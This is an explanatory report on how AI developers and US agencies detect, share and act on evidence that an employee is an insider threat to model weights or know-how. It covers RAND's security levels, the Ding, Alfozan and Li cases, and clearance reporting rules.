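# How findings that an AI developer's employee is a security risk are made, shared and acted on

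## What is an insider-threat finding, and why does it matter for model weights?

An insider threat is the risk that someone with authorised access to an organisation will use that access, knowingly or not, to cause harm. AI developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models (such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google), face this risk because some of their staff can access files that foreign governments and rival companies want. Suspicion of an employee may start with a colleague, an automated alert, an intelligence report from abroad or an entry in an old security file. The response depends largely on who holds that information and whether they can share it.

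### From a raw report to a decision

Two official American definitions of "insider" cover different people. One, in *Defining Insider Threats*, guidance from the federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), covers anyone who has or had authorised access to an organisation's resources, or knowledge of them. This includes contractors, repair staff and people who have left. Besides intentional threats, the guidance covers negligence, where an employee knows the policy but ignores it, and accidents, such as sending a sensitive document to a mistyped address.

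The rules for companies that do classified work are narrower. Such a company needs a facility clearance, which is the government's decision that the company is eligible for access to classified information. Its staff need personnel clearances, which are the same decision about individuals. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Acronyms and Definitions*, only cleared contractor staff count as insiders, and the relevant harm is to national security. An engineer at an AI developer who holds no clearance is therefore an insider under CISA's definition but not under the contractor rules, even if that engineer can open the company's most valuable files.

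Derogatory information is information suggesting that a person may be unreliable or open to pressure. The contractor rules call it "adverse information" and apply the term only to cleared employees. Agencies differ on how well supported the information has to be. In the official definitions quoted in IT Law Wiki's *Derogatory information*, the Department of Energy's covers only "factual and verifiable" unfavourable information, while the intelligence community's covers anything that reflects badly on a person's loyalty, reliability and trustworthiness. An anonymous tip could meet the intelligence community's definition immediately, but not the Department of Energy's until somebody checks it. The Department of Defense (1987) also had a category of "minor derogatory information", for items too small to justify action by themselves.

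A finding is derogatory information that someone has judged credible enough to act on. It falls well short of proof of wrongdoing, and it can be about an innocent person.

In an invented case, a colleague tells an AI developer's security team that Dana, an engineer who works on the systems that store the developer's models, has been advising a start-up abroad without declaring it. The team now has a raw report, which is one person's account and may be mistaken or spiteful. The National Insider Threat Task Force, which helps US government departments build programmes for such cases, cautions that a single indicator may mean little until other indicators put it in context.

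So the security team looks for context. Access logs show that Dana opened documents from two projects outside her own. Her manager had asked her to review one project, but nobody can explain why she opened documents from the other. Public company records list Dana as an adviser to the start-up, which trains similar models. An analyst concludes that she does hold the undeclared role, but that nothing suggests any file left the company. The analyst judges the concern credible, and that judgement is the finding. In a federal agency, an insider-threat "hub" does this work. According to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), the hub gathers and analyses information, identifies concerns and makes sure that an appropriate inquiry follows. *Insider Threat*, a page from ODNI's National Counterintelligence and Security Center (NCSC), describes the programmes as targeting anomalous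 activity rather than individuals, with lawyers and privacy officials helping to build in protections for employees, including whistleblowers.

After the finding, someone with authority has to decide what to do about Dana. The developer could suspend her access to the models and leave the rest of her work alone, watch her account more closely, ask her about the start-up, make a referral (hand the case to the FBI or another authority), or close the file. Under CISA's *Managing Insider Threats*, continued monitoring and other measures follow an assessment that the person has the interest, motive and ability to attempt a disruptive or destructive act. Dana plainly has the ability, but her interest and motive are guesses, and the Task Force notes that someone in her position may have no malicious intent and simply need help or training. Her manager suspends her access to the models for two weeks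 while the team talks to her. If she is innocent, the company loses some of her time and perhaps some of her goodwill, but the suspension may prevent the loss of model weights that the company could never recover.

### Why a stolen copy cannot come back

Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone with a copy can run the model without its developer. The nonprofit research organisation RAND (2024) focused a long study of AI security on them because they are the product of everything expensive about training: the computing power, the data and the accumulated improvements in method. RAND cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who copies the weights gets the model without having to assemble any of those inputs.

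A thief would still need the computing power to run the model, which RAND priced in 2024 at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The thief would also need the model's architecture, the structure into which the weights fit, but RAND warned that a thief might work it out from the weights themselves. Neither requirement would delay a government or a large company for long. Thiergart (2025) pointed out in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights, that whoever holds the weights can also remove the safety training that the developer added before release.

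Stealing weights means copying them, so the developer still has its own file and may not notice the theft. If it does, it can cancel passwords and go to court, but it cannot delete the weights from someone else's data centre, and every copy can be copied again. RAND counted at least one irreversible leak of a leading model, and arguably two, citing press reports about models from Meta and the French company Mistral. A stolen model loses some of its commercial value as developers train better ones, but a model that can help with a cyberattack keeps that dangerous ability after its successor comes out.

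The size of the file gives defenders some time. Suppose that a model has one trillion parameters, as engineers call the individual numbers, and that each takes up one byte:

- 1 trillion parameters × 1 byte = 1 terabyte, or 8 trillion bits
- 8 trillion bits ÷ 100 million bits per second = 80,000 seconds, or about 22 hours

One trillion is a round figure for illustration, though RAND also put frontier models in the range of terabytes. The transfer time depends heavily on the connection. It is a little over two hours at a gigabit a second, but about 93 days if the hardware around the weights limits outgoing data to one megabit a second. RAND included such hardware limits among its stronger protections, but the experts it interviewed disagreed about them. Some thought them extremely useful and nearly free of side effects, while others thought them ineffective and a serious obstacle to legitimate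 work. A monitoring system can catch a transfer that lasts 22 hours, but an exchange of letters between a company and a government agency takes longer than that, so a finding about an employee is most useful before any copying starts.

### What leaves in people's heads

An employee can take more than model weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), covers the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper, such as a training recipe or a new way of cleaning data. These insights can be found in code, documents, chat messages and people's memories. They range from a few sentences to tens of thousands of lines of code, and their length has little to do with their importance. Participants in the study's expert workshop thought that even the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind today's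 language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

Stolen weights can be used at once, but they give the recipient only one model. An insight is useful only once someone with chips, data and skilled engineers applies it, but it can then improve every model they train. The potential gain is large. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite estimates that better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023.

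Theft of weights and leaks of know-how also differ in the evidence they leave. Copying a terabyte leaves traces in logs, which a security team can use to support a finding. Because a conversation leaves no such traces, a finding about leaked know-how has to rely much more on evidence about the person, such as whom they meet, who pays them and what they have concealed. That evidence is more intrusive to collect and easier to misread, and much of it is held outside the company. Documents and source code fall in between, since they contain know-how but are copied as files. The case against Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, concerned this kind of material.

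When an employee leaves, a developer can shut off their access to the weights in a minute but can do nothing about what they remember. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list former employees as a separate route through which insights can leak, and their experts judged that attackers of every skill level, including amateurs, could use it.

### RAND's five Security Levels

RAND's 2024 study also introduced a scale, SL1 to SL5, that rates a developer's defences by the most capable attacker they can withstand. Each level corresponds to a type of attack operation with a rough size and budget.

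| Level | Whom the defences can probably stop | Rough scale of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with far fewer resources but significant access |
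| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, one year, up to $10 million, plus state resources |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion, plus state resources |

SL3 is the first level on the scale that covers insiders, whom RAND described as one of the biggest risks for a system at SL2. To reach SL3, a developer needs an insider-threat programme and a way for staff to report security risks. It also has to reduce the number of people with access to the weights and make the rest work through software that hinders copying. RAND's experts disagreed about how many people should keep access. Some insisted on a few dozen at most, and others called a reduction on that scale unnecessary or unworkable. SL4 adds a more advanced insider programme and occasional integrity tests of employees. RAND judged SL5 impossible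 to achieve in 2024 and expected it to require help from the national security community.

The insider at SL3 is someone with modest means, such as a disgruntled employee. An employee whom a foreign intelligence service has bribed, blackmailed or placed in the job has a state's backing, and SL3 does not guarantee protection against states. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, who extend the scale to algorithmic insights, rely on compartments at the fourth level so that a planted employee sees only one area of research, but they concede that such a person remains difficult to detect. They require government clearance, or equivalent vetting, only at the fifth level, and they call even that imperfect. A developer has little chance of learning on its own that a foreign service has recruited one of its engineers, but a government might already know.

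Outsiders cannot easily tell which security level developers have reached. RAND noted in 2024 that developers' voluntary safety frameworks had not yet set out concrete plans for security. Thiergart, who co-leads a cross-industry group of about 40 people working towards SL5, said in May 2025 that developers' levels were not public. She estimated that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, that a few might be starting on parts of SL4, and that some were much lower. If she was right, many developers were only then reaching SL3, the first level that deals with insiders at all. This is one well-placed person's estimate, and developers have had more than a year since then to improve their security.

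### Who holds the pieces

Suppose the start-up Dana advises is a front for a foreign intelligence service. Detecting and stopping such spying is called counterintelligence. In the United States, several bodies might each handle part of her case.

The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI), which investigates espionage and trade-secret theft inside the country, may have a file on the start-up that does not mention Dana. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) carries out most federal background investigations and oversees many of the companies cleared for classified work. If Dana once worked for a defence contractor, DCSA may still have her clearance file, including the foreign contacts she declared. ODNI coordinates the intelligence agencies and, through NCSC, leads the National Insider Threat Task Force jointly with the FBI. ODNI may have seen a report that a foreign service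 is recruiting at AI developers, but one that names no one. The National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign communications, has an AI Security Center that works with companies on protecting AI systems, and its staff may know that somebody abroad is trying to get this developer's weights.

If Dana had come to the country on a work visa, the Commerce Department might also know of her, because it handles licences for "deemed exports". Releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States legally counts as an export to that person's country. Her previous employer may know why she left. Her current employer's security team has the access logs, her personnel record and the colleague's tip.

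The FBI, DCSA and the developer each have only part of the information. The FBI suspects a company but has not linked an American to it. DCSA has an old file that caused no concern when it was new. The developer knows about an undeclared side job, which it would usually handle with a form and a meeting. Anyone who had all three pieces of information would keep Dana away from the weights for much longer than two weeks. But the FBI may be unwilling to describe a secret investigation to a company whose security staff hold no clearances, and the developer may see no reason to call the FBI about a form that Dana forgot to fill in.

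## What have the known insider cases at AI developers shown?

The two criminal cases with the fullest public record concern Linwei Ding, an engineer at Google, and Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer at OpenAI. In both, the company discovered the problem and then told the FBI. A third case began when Elon Musk's company xAI sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, in civil court. None of the three is known to involve theft of model weights, and there appears to be no public case of an employee stealing a frontier model's weights from any developer. The leaked models that RAND counted came from Meta and Mistral, and neither company's staff are known to have leaked them.

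### Linwei Ding at Google

Google hired Ding in 2019 to write software for the data centres where it trains and runs large AI models, so he had legitimate access to confidential documents about them. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing In California Arrested For Theft*, which announced the first charges, he copied such documents to a personal cloud account from 21 May 2022 until 2 May 2023.

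Three weeks after the first upload, the head of the start-up Beijing Rongshu Lianzhi Technology offered Ding the job of chief technology officer. The indictment listed the salary as about $14,800 a month, according to Law360's *Ex-Google Software Engineer Stole AI Secrets, Feds Say* (2024). Ding was in China from late October 2022 to late March 2023 and took part in meetings to raise money for Rongshu. By the end of May 2023 he had founded his own company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, and on 24 November he pitched it to investors in Beijing. A Zhisuan document proposed to "replicate and upgrade" Google's computing platform for use in China. He had not told Google about either company.

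The files described Google's custom AI chips, its systems built on graphics processors, a networking card, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. They would help someone build a data centre for training models, but they contained no model. Published counts of the files vary. The first indictment mentioned more than 500 files, and the second, announced in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment Charges Chinese National*, more than 1,000. Prosecutors later gave a total of 1,255 documents and roughly 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer's AI secrets case*. The trial focused on 105 documents that the government said contained trade secrets, which probably explains why the verdict announcement mentioned only "more than two thousand pages".

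Google's first alert came about 18 months after the first upload. In late 2023, according to Tech Newsday's *Former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets for China-linked startups*, the company noticed that Ding had uploaded more files, to a different personal account, while he was in China. An investigator questioned him, and he signed a statement saying he had deleted them. He did not mention the hundreds of files he had uploaded earlier, and the investigator did not know about those files or about Zhisuan. Ding kept his access for another 20 days, according to Cyberhaven, which sells software for preventing data theft. That December he downloaded the earlier files from the cloud to his own computer.

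The Wire China reports that Google's security staff received a tip about Ding's activities in Beijing on 29 December. They suspended his network access, locked his work devices remotely and reviewed the company's records. The logs showed his earlier uploads. Security footage showed a colleague scanning Ding's badge at a Google building on three days in December when Ding was in China, and the colleague told Google that Ding had asked for this. Google referred the case to law enforcement, and the FBI arrested Ding on 6 March 2024, 68 days after the tip. Robert Tripp, the agent in charge of the FBI's regional office, said the bureau can speed up such investigations when it already has a relationship with the company.

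Accounts differ on how Google caught Ding. The indictment stresses Google's discovery that he had appeared in Beijing as Zhisuan's chief executive. *When Trusted Access Becomes A Threat* (McConnell, 2026), a law firm's commentary, reports that prosecutors at trial spoke of Google detecting anomalous activity. Both are probably right. The alert concerned only one batch of files, and the investigator settled the matter by having Ding sign a statement. The news from Beijing prompted Google to search a year and a half of logs, which already contained the evidence. If the investigator had run that search in early December, Google might have found the uploaded files before Ding moved them to his own computer.

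### Why the espionage convictions fell

Prosecutors first charged Ding with four counts of stealing trade secrets. In February 2025 they raised that to seven, one for each category of material, and added seven counts of economic espionage. Economic espionage carries up to 15 years in prison per count, compared with 10 for trade secret theft, but it also requires proof that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government or a body tied to one.

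Ding's defence argued at trial that the documents were not trade secrets, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent*. On 29 January 2026, the jury deliberated for three hours and convicted him on all 14 counts. An FBI official called it the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges, in a statement reported in The Indian Express' *Ex-Google engineer convicted in US for stealing AI secrets for Chinese company* (2026).

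That part of the verdict stood for less than seven months. In June Judge Vince Chhabria refused Ding a new trial, and MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026) quotes him on the "overwhelming evidence" that Ding meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan. It was harder to prove that Ding also meant to benefit the Chinese government, because prosecutors' best evidence of a link to the state came from after the thefts they had charged. Those thefts took place between May 2022 and April 2023. Later in 2023, Ding applied to a government talent programme in Shanghai and discussed working with state bodies.

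According to Courthouse News, the prosecutors replied that a jury could reasonably trace the plan back to the first uploads, and that the December 2023 download was part of the same continuing crime. Chhabria thought that the theft was complete by April 2023, and that the prosecutors had never asked the jury to treat the December download as a theft. On 20 August he acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts. In his order, quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026), he also observed that nothing at trial had indicated that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government.

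The theft convictions stand for now, but Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. On 1 September Chhabria sentenced him to one day less than 12 months in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. The defence had asked for three months of home confinement. Chhabria considered the standard range of zero to six months too low for what Ding had done, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. In October the US government imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities connected with Ding, according to Hess's *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* (2026).

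Google's decision to lock him out remains sound despite the acquittal. By the end of December 2023, the company knew that the engineer had copied hundreds of confidential files and hidden a business that could use them. That was ample evidence for finding him a security risk, whoever in China stood to gain. The Chinese government's role mattered in the criminal case, and the court took almost two and a half years from the arrest to rule on it.

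### Abdulrahman Alfozan at OpenAI

The case against Alfozan moved much faster and is still open. He has pleaded not guilty and is presumed innocent. Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi citizen and permanent resident of the United States, joined OpenAI as an engineer in July 2025.

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder hidden behind a television in a conference room that executives used for confidential meetings. They found it during a routine check, according to Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, a Romanian broadcaster's summary of Financial Times reporting. Investigators believe it had been there for two days. OpenAI used its own AI models to analyse the hardware and trace its origin, according to The News International's *FBI arrests OpenAI engineer accused of planting hidden recording device in office*. According to the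 criminal complaint, as reported in Yeni Şafak's *Saudi OpenAI engineer arrested over 'covert recording device'*, security footage showed Alfozan, the engineer accused of planting the recorder, near the room several times, although he was not authorised to attend meetings there, and security staff found a second recorder in his bag. OpenAI referred the case to the FBI and said it had found no sign that he had improperly accessed or extracted model weights, source code or customer data.

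FBI agents arrested Alfozan on 9 October, nine days after the discovery, and OpenAI dismissed him the same day. Press coverage does not make clear when OpenAI identified him or how much access he still had before his arrest. Cutting off a suspect's access protects the company's files but also alerts the suspect, who may then flee. Alfozan had a one-way ticket to Riyadh for 12 October.

Prosecutors charged Alfozan only with using a device to intercept oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison. The charge does not allege spying or theft of trade secrets. In a memorandum of 18 October, prosecutors asked the court to keep him in jail. According to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*, the memorandum also described frequent messages between Alfozan and a member of the Saudi royal family, who urged him to come home and join a new Saudi AI initiative.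 Alfozan agreed, but said he would not leave until his OpenAI stock vested. Prosecutors also cited searches he had made inside the company about its meetings with Saudi officials.

The memorandum does not allege that the royal directed the engineer to record anything. According to The Straits Times' *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*, it leaves open whether the engineer wanted to help a foreign government, improve his own business prospects or both.

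Some of this could have an innocent explanation. Alfozan was OpenAI's only Saudi employee, and the Saudi communications minister attended a round table he hosted in San Francisco in September. A person in his position could well be curious about Saudi officials visiting his own office. His contacts and searches alone would have supported only a weak finding. The hidden recorder is much harder to explain. According to Antena 3, his lawyers have described him as an over-curious tinkerer with no worse intentions.

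On 19 October, Magistrate Judge Alex Tse ordered Alfozan held because of a "significant" risk that he would not return to court. Prosecutors had pointed to the ticket and said that his wife and baby had left the day after his arrest, on tickets that a Saudi military official had paid for. They also cited a former Twitter employee, accused of helping Saudi officials, who left the country before prosecutors could charge him. Alfozan's lawyer at the time replied that his client had a US citizenship interview on 6 November and would put up $1 million in assets.

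In November prosecutors conceded that they knew of nothing to show that Alfozan was a spy, a foreign government's agent or a thief of trade secrets. His new lawyer, David Rizk, cited their lack of new evidence in a new motion for his release. Prosecutors still opposed bail. In a filing on 23 November they described hundreds of audio files from his laptop, totalling more than 160 hours. Dozens of the files captured OpenAI meetings over three weeks in September, and at least one captured a meeting between OpenAI and a foreign government. Engadget's *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government* summarised a filing in which prosecutors alleged that he had uploaded some of the recordings to online storage.

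If the prosecutors are right, OpenAI was slower to catch the problem than it first appeared. Staff found the recorder after two days, but by then someone would have been recording the company's meetings for most of September without anyone noticing.

On 24 November Tse released Alfozan on a $1 million bond, with a GPS ankle monitor and a curfew. "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now," he said, according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. At the same hearing a prosecutor, Nick Parker, said that investigators had found trade-secret material on Alfozan's computer. This need not contradict the previous week's concession, since an engineer can have confidential files without having stolen them. But more charges remain possible. Prosecutors have objected to any assumption that their investigation is complete,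 according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026), a blog's summary of CNBC's reporting. Rizk expects most or all of the government's concerns to "prove illusory". The court has set the trial for 20 January 2027, though the defence plans to ask for a delay.

### xAI's lawsuit against Xuechen Li

Li joined xAI in early 2024 and was one of about 20 early engineers on Grok, its language model. According to xAI's complaint, as reported in The San Francisco Standard's *xAI sues former engineer, alleging he stole trade secrets* (2025), Li sold about $7 million of xAI shares back to the company in the summer of 2025. On 25 July, the day the last of the money became available, he allegedly copied confidential documents from his work laptop to a personal system. He resigned three days later, having accepted a job at OpenAI, and signed a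 statement that he had returned the company's property and deleted any copies. xAI says he has admitted taking the material, verbally and in a handwritten document. Li did not respond to the newspaper's request for comment.

xAI filed its suit on 28 August, 34 days after the alleged copying. A civil suit has practical attractions for an employer. The company decides when to file, needs no prosecutor to agree, and has to meet a lower standard of proof than a criminal court would demand. It also has no power to arrest anyone or search a home.

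xAI then sued OpenAI too. On 15 June 2026 Judge Rita Lin dismissed that case because xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced Li to take trade secrets, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI* (2026). Chen (2026) reported in *xAI's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of stealing trade secrets has been thrown out* that the judge dismissed it with prejudice, which means xAI cannot bring the same claims again. There appears to be no reported judgment in xAI's separate suit against Li.

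### How the cases came to light

| | Ding (Google) | Alfozan (OpenAI) | Li (xAI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material | Chip and data-centre designs | Recordings of meetings (alleged) | Confidential documents (alleged) |
| First sign | A later upload from China, then a tip about his company | A recorder found in a routine check | Not clear from press reports |
| Time from first known act to discovery | About 18 months to the alert, 19 to the full picture | Two days for the recorder; several weeks for the recordings, if prosecutors are right | 34 days at most |
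| Where the company took it | Law enforcement | The FBI | A civil court |
| Position in late November 2026 | Guilty of theft, acquitted of espionage, appealing | On bail, awaiting trial | No reported judgment against Li |

The public record does not show a government agency warning the company first in any of the three cases. The employer gave information to the authorities or to a court. In the two criminal cases, the employer started from something it could see on its own network or premises. It did not yet know about the person's life elsewhere, such as Ding's companies or Alfozan's messages. Google learned about Ding's companies from a tip, and Alfozan's messages became public only through the criminal investigation.

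Google and xAI also each accepted a signed statement about deleted files from an engineer who, according to the company, was hiding what he had taken. Such a statement may help in court because it shows that the employee knew the rules, but it is of little use as a security check unless someone compares it with the logs.

### Why the known cases are a biased sample

Three cases are too few to support a rate of any kind, and some kinds of case are more likely than others to become public. Most obviously, all three involved files or a device, which leave traces that know-how passed on in conversation does not. Careless people are also easier to catch. Ding appeared before investors in Beijing while Google still employed him. A more discreet person with the same files might never have prompted a tip, so Ding's 19 months is a poor guide to how long a careful thief would last.

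Employers decide which cases anyone else hears about. A company that catches someone can dismiss them quietly to avoid a trial, which would bring bad publicity and legal arguments over which of its documents are valuable. Google has reported at least one other case. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Silicon Valley Engineers Charged With Stealing Trade Secrets From Leading Tech Companies* announced charges against three engineers over material from Google and other firms, and some of that material allegedly went to Iran. McConnell notes that Google had promptly reported its suspicions in that case. Google may appear in more prosecutions partly because it refers more of what it finds to the authorities.

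Prosecutors also select cases, and they prefer those they can prove in open court. A case that rests on an intercepted message or a source abroad may never lead to a public charge, because a trial would expose how the government got its information. The lack of any government warning in these three cases is therefore weak evidence about how often agencies warn developers. A warning that worked would probably lead the developer to move the engineer to another project, leaving no court record.

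All three men are foreign nationals, two Chinese and one Saudi. This is not evidence that foreign staff are more likely to steal, because if security teams and investigators look harder at foreign staff, they will find more cases among them whatever the true rates are. Trump administration officials have publicly described the employment of Chinese nationals at AI companies as a vulnerability. Departures may distort the sample in the same way, since employers tend to check people who are leaving, though people may well also take things before they leave. Ding resigned within weeks of his last download, Li resigned three days after the alleged copying, and Alfozan had booked a flight.

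Most of these filters hide cases, which suggests that there have been more thefts than the public knows about, though nobody can say how many. "Catching one guy means there are half a dozen out there," Randy Watt, who runs a firm that sells security assessments, told the Wall Street Journal in an article republished by Mint, but he offered no data for that ratio. Early accounts can also overstate the problem, because they tend to include the government's worst suspicions. For example, a count of AI espionage convictions would have included Ding in February 2026 but not in September.

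## How does the security clearance system collect and pass on derogatory information?

Google and OpenAI each reported their suspicions to the FBI. Federal rules set out when companies that do classified work must make such reports and to whom. Defence contractors have reported on their own staff under such rules since at least the early 1960s, so employers and the government have long experience of exchanging derogatory information, most of which goes from employers to the government.

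### From sponsorship to a decision

Suppose that Dana, the engineer in the earlier invented case, worked for a defence contractor before the AI developer hired her. She could not have applied for a personnel clearance herself. According to DCSA's *FAQs* for company security officers, the company decides that a job on a classified contract needs access to classified information, then asks the government to process the person in that job. The company can begin this process before she starts work if she has accepted a written offer. Only the government can grant, refuse or revoke the clearance.

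Dana fills in Standard Form 86 (SF-86), a long questionnaire about her life. Applicants are advised to list ten years of jobs without a gap and to include every warning or reprimand, even a spoken one. If a former employer would say that it fired her, she should list that too, even if she disagrees. Dana herself may therefore report an old employer's complaint to the government.

Investigators then check what she has written. For a Secret clearance, they look at government records, local records and her credit history. Top Secret, the highest of the three levels, requires a fuller background investigation that also covers a spouse or live-in partner.

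An adjudicator, the official who decides the case, applies the 13 guidelines in Directive 4, the *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017), issued by the Director of National Intelligence as Security Executive Agent. The guidelines cover matters such as foreign influence, debt, alcohol and criminal conduct. Each one lists facts that raise a concern and facts that reduce it, and the adjudicator weighs them against the person's whole record, good and bad. Dana's unpaid advice to a start-up abroad would raise a concern under the guideline on outside activities, and so would her failure to declare it. It would help her if a security office had reviewed the role and found no conflict, or if she gave up the role once told it was a conflict.

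Several of the guidelines apply to a private employer's secrets as well as the government's. The one on protected information expressly includes proprietary information. Another covers storing such information on an unauthorised computer system, and a third covers breaking a written commitment to an employer. If a cleared engineer copied confidential chip designs to a personal account, as Ding did at Google, an adjudicator could revoke the clearance even though the designs were not classified.

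The government needs much less proof to refuse a clearance than to convict someone of a crime. Access must be "clearly consistent" with the national interest, and "any doubt shall be resolved in favor of the national security". An adjudicator who shared the trial judge's doubts about Ding's links to the Chinese state would have had to count them against him. A refused clearance is therefore weak evidence that someone is disloyal, and the reason for it may have nothing to do with loyalty. In a case that Administrative Judge Foreman (2026) decided in May, the government refused a clearance to a contractor's employee because of his finances. He submitted his SF-86 in September 2024, DCSA sent him its concerns in August 2025, and the refusal came nine months later, about 19 months after he applied.

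Besides approving or denying a clearance outright, adjudicators can approve it with a warning about future incidents, or on conditions such as extra monitoring, restricted access or regular financial statements. An AI developer might want the same range of options when deciding how much access an engineer should have to its model weights.

Once the government has cleared Dana, continuous vetting begins. Automated checks look for new entries in records about her, and she still has to submit an updated SF-86 every five years. The Department of Defense's *Financial Readiness Security Clearance Tool Kit*, written for military readers, explains that adjudicators review any alert from these checks against the guidelines before they act on it. The checks are good at finding recorded events, such as an unpaid debt, but are much less likely to reveal an unpaid advisory role in another country, so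 the system also depends on reports from people.

### What companies and cleared staff must report

Part 117 of Title 32 of the Code of Federal Regulations, the rule for the National Industrial Security Program, sets out the main duties of contractors. A cleared company must appoint a senior official to run its insider-threat programme and train its cleared staff to recognise and report warning signs. Its facility security officer, the employee who manages clearances, usually handles the reports.

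The Code of Federal Regulations' *Reporting requirements* requires a company to report any adverse information it learns about a cleared employee to the agency that oversees it (DCSA, for most defence contractors), but forbids it to report "rumor or innuendo". If a colleague tells the security officer that Dana "seems a bit close to some people abroad", that is probably rumour. If an invitation names her as the start-up's adviser, the company can check that and must report it. Companies have to judge which information is rumour, and a cautious one could use the ban as a reason to wait.

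The company must also report contacts that suggest a foreign intelligence service may be targeting a cleared employee. If it dismisses an employee such as Dana, it must still report adverse information about them.

A contractor must also report to the FBI when it learns of "actual, probable, or possible espionage", sabotage, terrorism or subversive activities at any of its locations. It must promptly write to the nearest FBI field office and send a copy to the overseeing agency. It can telephone first, but it must still report in writing, whatever the FBI decides to do with the report. Because the rule covers possible espionage, the contractor does not have to establish who was behind a theft before reporting it.

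Since June 2017, Directive 3 has required cleared people to report their own unofficial foreign travel and foreign contacts, according to the Defense Logistics Agency. Training slides from FISWG, an industrial security group, also list foreign business interests, bank accounts and property, as well as marriage, contact with the media and treatment for alcohol or drug problems. It would be hard for Dana to report honestly and omit the advisory role.

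Clearance holders must also report on each other. Adamo Security's *Understand the new guidelines and requirements from SEAD-3 for reporting*, a summary from a company that builds secure facilities, lists what they must report about a colleague. The list includes refusal to follow security rules, heavy debt, unexplained wealth, alcohol abuse, illegal drug use and any behaviour that makes someone worry that the colleague could compromise security. The duty is broad, but people often stay silent about their colleagues.

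DCSA also receives information from outside these two channels. Its *Maintaining Personnel Vetting Clearances* lists company security officers, other government agencies, investigators and "anyone who knows the person" among the possible sources of an incident report, the entry used to notify adjudicators of a new concern. A neighbour's suspicion might therefore reach Dana's file even if a company could not properly pass it on, and an adjudicator would have to decide how much weight to give it. Under Directive 4, adjudicators can treat a concern about personal conduct as less serious if the claim behind it is unsubstantiated or comes from a doubtful source.

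### What agencies must tell the FBI

*Coordination of counterintelligence activities* (50 U.S.C. 3381) also requires the head of every executive department and agency to make sure that the FBI is told immediately of any sign that someone may have disclosed classified information without authority to a foreign power or its agent. This applies wherever the information comes from, so if the NSA intercepted a message abroad that quoted a classified American document, it would have to tell the FBI.

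The law also requires the FBI to give agencies, in good time, any espionage information about their own personnel, operations or information. When the FBI begins a full espionage investigation of an executive-branch employee, it must notify that employee's agency. The agency must then consult the FBI before questioning the person, giving them a polygraph test or doing anything else likely to alert them.

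Sometimes the agency leaves the suspect in the job so that investigators can learn more. The FBI gives the agency head a written assessment of how the agency's actions could affect the investigation, and the agency head uses it in deciding whether the person should stay. The FBI and the agency head then keep reviewing that decision together.

These duties have two limits that matter for AI developers. The duty to alert the FBI applies only when classified information may have reached a foreign power. Evidence that a foreign service had obtained an unclassified model's weights would not trigger it, though an agency could still choose to tell the FBI. The FBI's duties to notify and consult cover departments and agencies and do not mention companies. An agency might therefore know that the FBI was investigating someone who worked on its contract while that person's employer did not.

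Leaving a suspect in place is also riskier with model weights than with most secrets. An agency can limit which documents a suspect sees and try to estimate the damage from each one, but an engineer with access to the weights might need to copy them only once. If investigators wanted to leave Dana in place, somebody would first need to remove her access to the weights without making her suspicious.

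### What the employer hears back

Companies and DCSA exchange much of this information through the Defense Information System for Security (DISS), a government database. Company security officers use it to file incident reports and message adjudicators. They can also check whether an employee is eligible for access and enrolled in continuous vetting, according to DCSA. So if Dana's security officer had filed a detailed account of her links to the start-up, the officer could later check whether her eligibility had changed.

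If the government proposes to refuse or revoke Dana's clearance, it explains its concerns to her in a Statement of Reasons. According to DCSA's *Requesting Adjudication and Vetting Records*, she can request the records behind it with proof of her identity, or through a lawyer who has her written permission. She can contest the decision at a hearing, though her rights of appeal are limited. DCSA's records office will not answer questions about a pending decision and refers people to their company's security officer for help.

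The employee's security officer may know little more than she does. A security office may handle the paperwork for a Statement of Reasons, but ClearanceJobs Blog's *Security Clearance Process* notes that officers often do not know what the issues are unless the applicant shares them. The blog was discussing guidance that DCSA's predecessor published for military and civilian government staff, so practice at companies today may differ. DCSA may ask for a new SF-86 after an incident report. The request shows the company that a review is under way, but not what prompted it, unless the company filed the report.

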